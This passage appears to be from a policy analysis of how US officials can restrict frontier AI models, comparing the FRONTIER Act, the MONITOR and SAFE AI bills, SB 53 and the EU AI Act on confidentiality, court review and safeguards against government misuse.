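Officials can restrict a model informally, through a request backed by their other powers, or under a law that requires approval before release. A Cato Institute article argues that the current informal system can be worse than a formal one. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had not published a standard for what made a model safe. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to Cato, the government later justified the restriction with verbal evidence rather than an expert report, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get it lifted.

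A licensing law would normally require officials to give reasons, allow appeals and answer to Congress. Cato wants Congress to write a narrower law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. It does not want a licensing agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, whose approval process it considers deeply flawed.

Opponents reply that a formal veto would give every future administration a political tool. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once a company needs permission to release a product. He points out that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could have held up all of the company's new models. He also expects approval to be slow, noting that safety reviews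 of new aircraft take five to nine years.

Castro wrote while the June order was still under discussion. Within weeks, the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market without any licensing law, which weakens his argument that avoiding a formal approval requirement would protect developers. But a formal veto could still do harm. Under a licensing law, officials could delay models routinely and with much less legal risk, without relying on a poorly suited export control.

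A formal law is a better safeguard if it replaces the government's informal tools. If Congress added a veto but left those tools in place, officials could use whichever had the weakest checks.

The July FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way, and a developer could sue if one tried. But officials could avoid the rule by citing a smaller danger or a different reason, such as a supplier's reliability. The rule might not have stopped the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and it would have applied to the June directive only if officials had said the danger was that severe.

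The bill also gives the secretary considerable power before a court can intervene. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so the government could repeat the 18-day shutdown of June 2026 without ordinary court review. It could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The developer could request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to share the evidence and justify the order, but the secretary would choose the hearing officer. A final order would last 90 days, and a federal court in Washington could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

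An order could also apply only to particular people or uses. That would let officials stop a dangerous use without shutting down the whole model, but it could let them choose which customers kept access.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model, and the judge would not defer to the department's view. This would be a strong protection against coercion, but a model that was already spreading or helping an attacker might do serious damage before the judge ruled. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, also objects that the bill would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A compromise would let officials act immediately but require a judge to approve the order within a few days.

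### Confidentiality and review in the main laws and bills

The July FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 and Article 78 of the EU's AI Act all require officials to protect developers' secrets, but their limits on reuse differ.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access inside government | Incident and internal-risk reports only for staff with a specific need to know | The same rule for reports on internal use | Officials must keep information confidential |
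| Limit on reuse | None stated | None stated; the state must weigh risks before sharing reports | Collect only what is strictly necessary, and delete it when the purpose ends |
| Other recipients | State attorneys general who opt in | Governor, legislature, other state agencies, federal government | Foreign regulators that have confidentiality agreements |
| Public records | Assessments exempt | Incident and internal-risk reports exempt | Trade secrets protected |
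| Power to stop a model and court review | Emergency orders; ordinary review only of final orders | No power to stop a model; courts decide on penalties | Separate articles allow restrictions, which EU courts can review |

A "need to know" rule is a weak limit because what an official needs to know depends on the job they have been given. A trade negotiator may need to know a model's capabilities to plan a negotiation, even though the developer reported them for safety reasons. The FRONTIER Act's public-records exemption also covers licensed evaluators' assessments but not incident reports, so developers would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets to protect incident reports.

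Article 78 comes closest to a use limitation because it ties both collecting and deleting information to a purpose, but it does not expressly ban the Commission from using the information for something else in the meantime. EU competition law is clearer, because Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to use information from its investigations only for the purpose for which it was acquired, with limited exceptions. Adding a similar sentence to the FRONTIER Act or SB 53 would fill the largest gap in either.

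Two American bills from December 2026 would give the government more power than the FRONTIER Act would. According to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, based on assessments by independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

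The SAFE AI Act could reveal a secret project much earlier than pre-launch tests would. It also carries the greatest risk of misuse, because evaluators working inside a company would see its plans, methods and key staff every day. A strict use limitation would therefore matter more in this bill than in one that relied on written reports. The MONITOR Act would keep more of a developer's secrets with outside evaluators, but its approval requirement would give officials leverage before every launch.

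Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse in that period by making the limits on reuse and the right to court review take effect at the same time as that power.

### Which safeguards help against which misuse

The safeguards work better in combination. For example, a use limitation makes misuse illegal, while keeping access logs and sharing the information with several recipients make misuse easier to discover. None of the safeguards is strong against all four main forms of misuse.

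| Safeguard | Coercion | Seizure | Favoritism | Hostile use abroad or at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use limitation with a right to sue | Moderate; private threats are hard to prove | Weak in an emergency, when Congress may lift it | Strong if someone discovers the misuse | Moderate; secret legal authority may override it |
| Independent testing body | Moderate; testers can refuse to help | Weak; the president can use other agencies | Moderate; depends on secure leadership and funding | Weak if the NSA tests models separately |
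| Several recipients | Moderate; others can expose a threat | Moderate; others can dispute the justification | Moderate; others can compare decisions | Moderate; committees can review operations |
| Published criteria and decisions | Moderate for orders, weak for phone calls | Weak; the key evidence may stay classified | Strong for formal decisions | Weak; operations stay secret |
| Access logs | Weak | Weak | Moderate; they narrow the list of suspects | Strong while the model stays on monitored servers |
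| Verification without disclosure | Weak; officials still see results | Moderate; it hides weights and methods | Moderate; it hides methods but not scores | Strong if the government gets no copy |
| Exclusive legal procedure with prompt court review | Strong if officials can't use other powers instead | Moderate; a court may be too late to stop copying | Moderate; officials must give reasons | Weak; it covers restrictions on models, not their use |
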